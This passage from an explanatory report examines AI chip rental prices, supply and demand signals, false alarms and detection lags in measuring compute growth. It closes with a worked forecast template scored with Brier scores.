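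Rental price trends also depend on what is being rented. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips, says groups of up to about 5,000 chips are getting cheaper while tightly connected clusters are getting more expensive (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). Price measures differ even for a single chip model. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

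New supply explains much of the fall. Parekh (2026) argues in *AI* that US limits on Chinese companies' use of rented chips may free capacity for American developers just as other chips come up for rent. The H200s that Anthropic gave up amount to only about 4% of the compute it was using at the end of 2025, and the company may simply prefer newer chips.

There are also signs of weaker spending. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices have plunged this year because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, so usage has surged while spending has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest users of AI are slowing their spending the most. Developers pay for chips with revenue, so this could eventually reduce orders. Overall, the evidence fits an easing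 shortage better than a collapse in demand. That judgment would reverse if rents fell well below their September level and growth in new capacity slowed.

### False alarms and how long to wait

The most common false alarms come from uneven timing. Chip sales slow while buyers wait for a new generation, as may be happening before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the sales data. A recovery within two or three quarters of the new chip's launch would suggest a false alarm. Model progress is uneven too. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's internal capability index rose by six months' worth of progress in three months when the company introduced Mythos, then returned to its old pace for the next two months. Comparing only those two periods would make progress appear to be slowing.

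Delayed releases and unreleased models can make progress look slower than it is inside companies. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Comparing models by the date they finished training would remove most of this distortion, but companies rarely publish that date. Exhausted tests are easier to detect because scores on them bunch near the maximum, while harder tests still separate the models.

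A change of measure can also be mistaken for a slowdown. Epoch AI has reported that total computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the capacity added each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. These figures measure different things over different periods, so the gap between them is not evidence of a slowdown. Epoch AI also spreads Nvidia's sales across calendar quarters, because the company's financial quarters don't match them, and this can blur a sudden change.

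Smaller slowdowns take more quarters of data to detect. Suppose the old trend was exactly 2.5-fold growth a year in new capacity, and each quarterly estimate has independent errors and a 90% interval whose upper end is twice its lower end. The estimated growth rate would then differ from the old one by two standard errors after about four quarters if new capacity stops growing, six if its growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, and nine if it falls to twofold. A mild slowdown that began today would therefore not be clear until early 2029. Rents and order backlogs can provide earlier hints, but one bad quarter of sales is very weak evidence of a slowdown.

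### A template for a forecast

A forecast that others can score has to settle in advance what will count. The probabilities below are placeholders.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Computing capacity of AI chips sold in a calendar year, in H100-equivalents |
| Source | Epoch AI's chip sales data, as published on June 30, 2029 |
| Event | The total for 2028 is less than twice the total for 2027 |
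| Probability | 35% |
| Cause, if it happens | 60% short supply, 40% weak demand |
| Test of the cause | Weak demand if B300 rents fall more than 30% during 2028, otherwise short supply |
| Date of first review | January 2028, using rents, HBM contracts and equipment orders |
| Void if | Epoch AI stops publishing the data or changes its method without revising 2027 |

A common way to score the result is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 35% scores 0.42 if the event happens and 0.12 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Making a separate forecast for each year from 2027 to 2030 gives four scores instead of one, which helps distinguish a forecaster who was wrong about the slowdown from one who was wrong only about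 the year.
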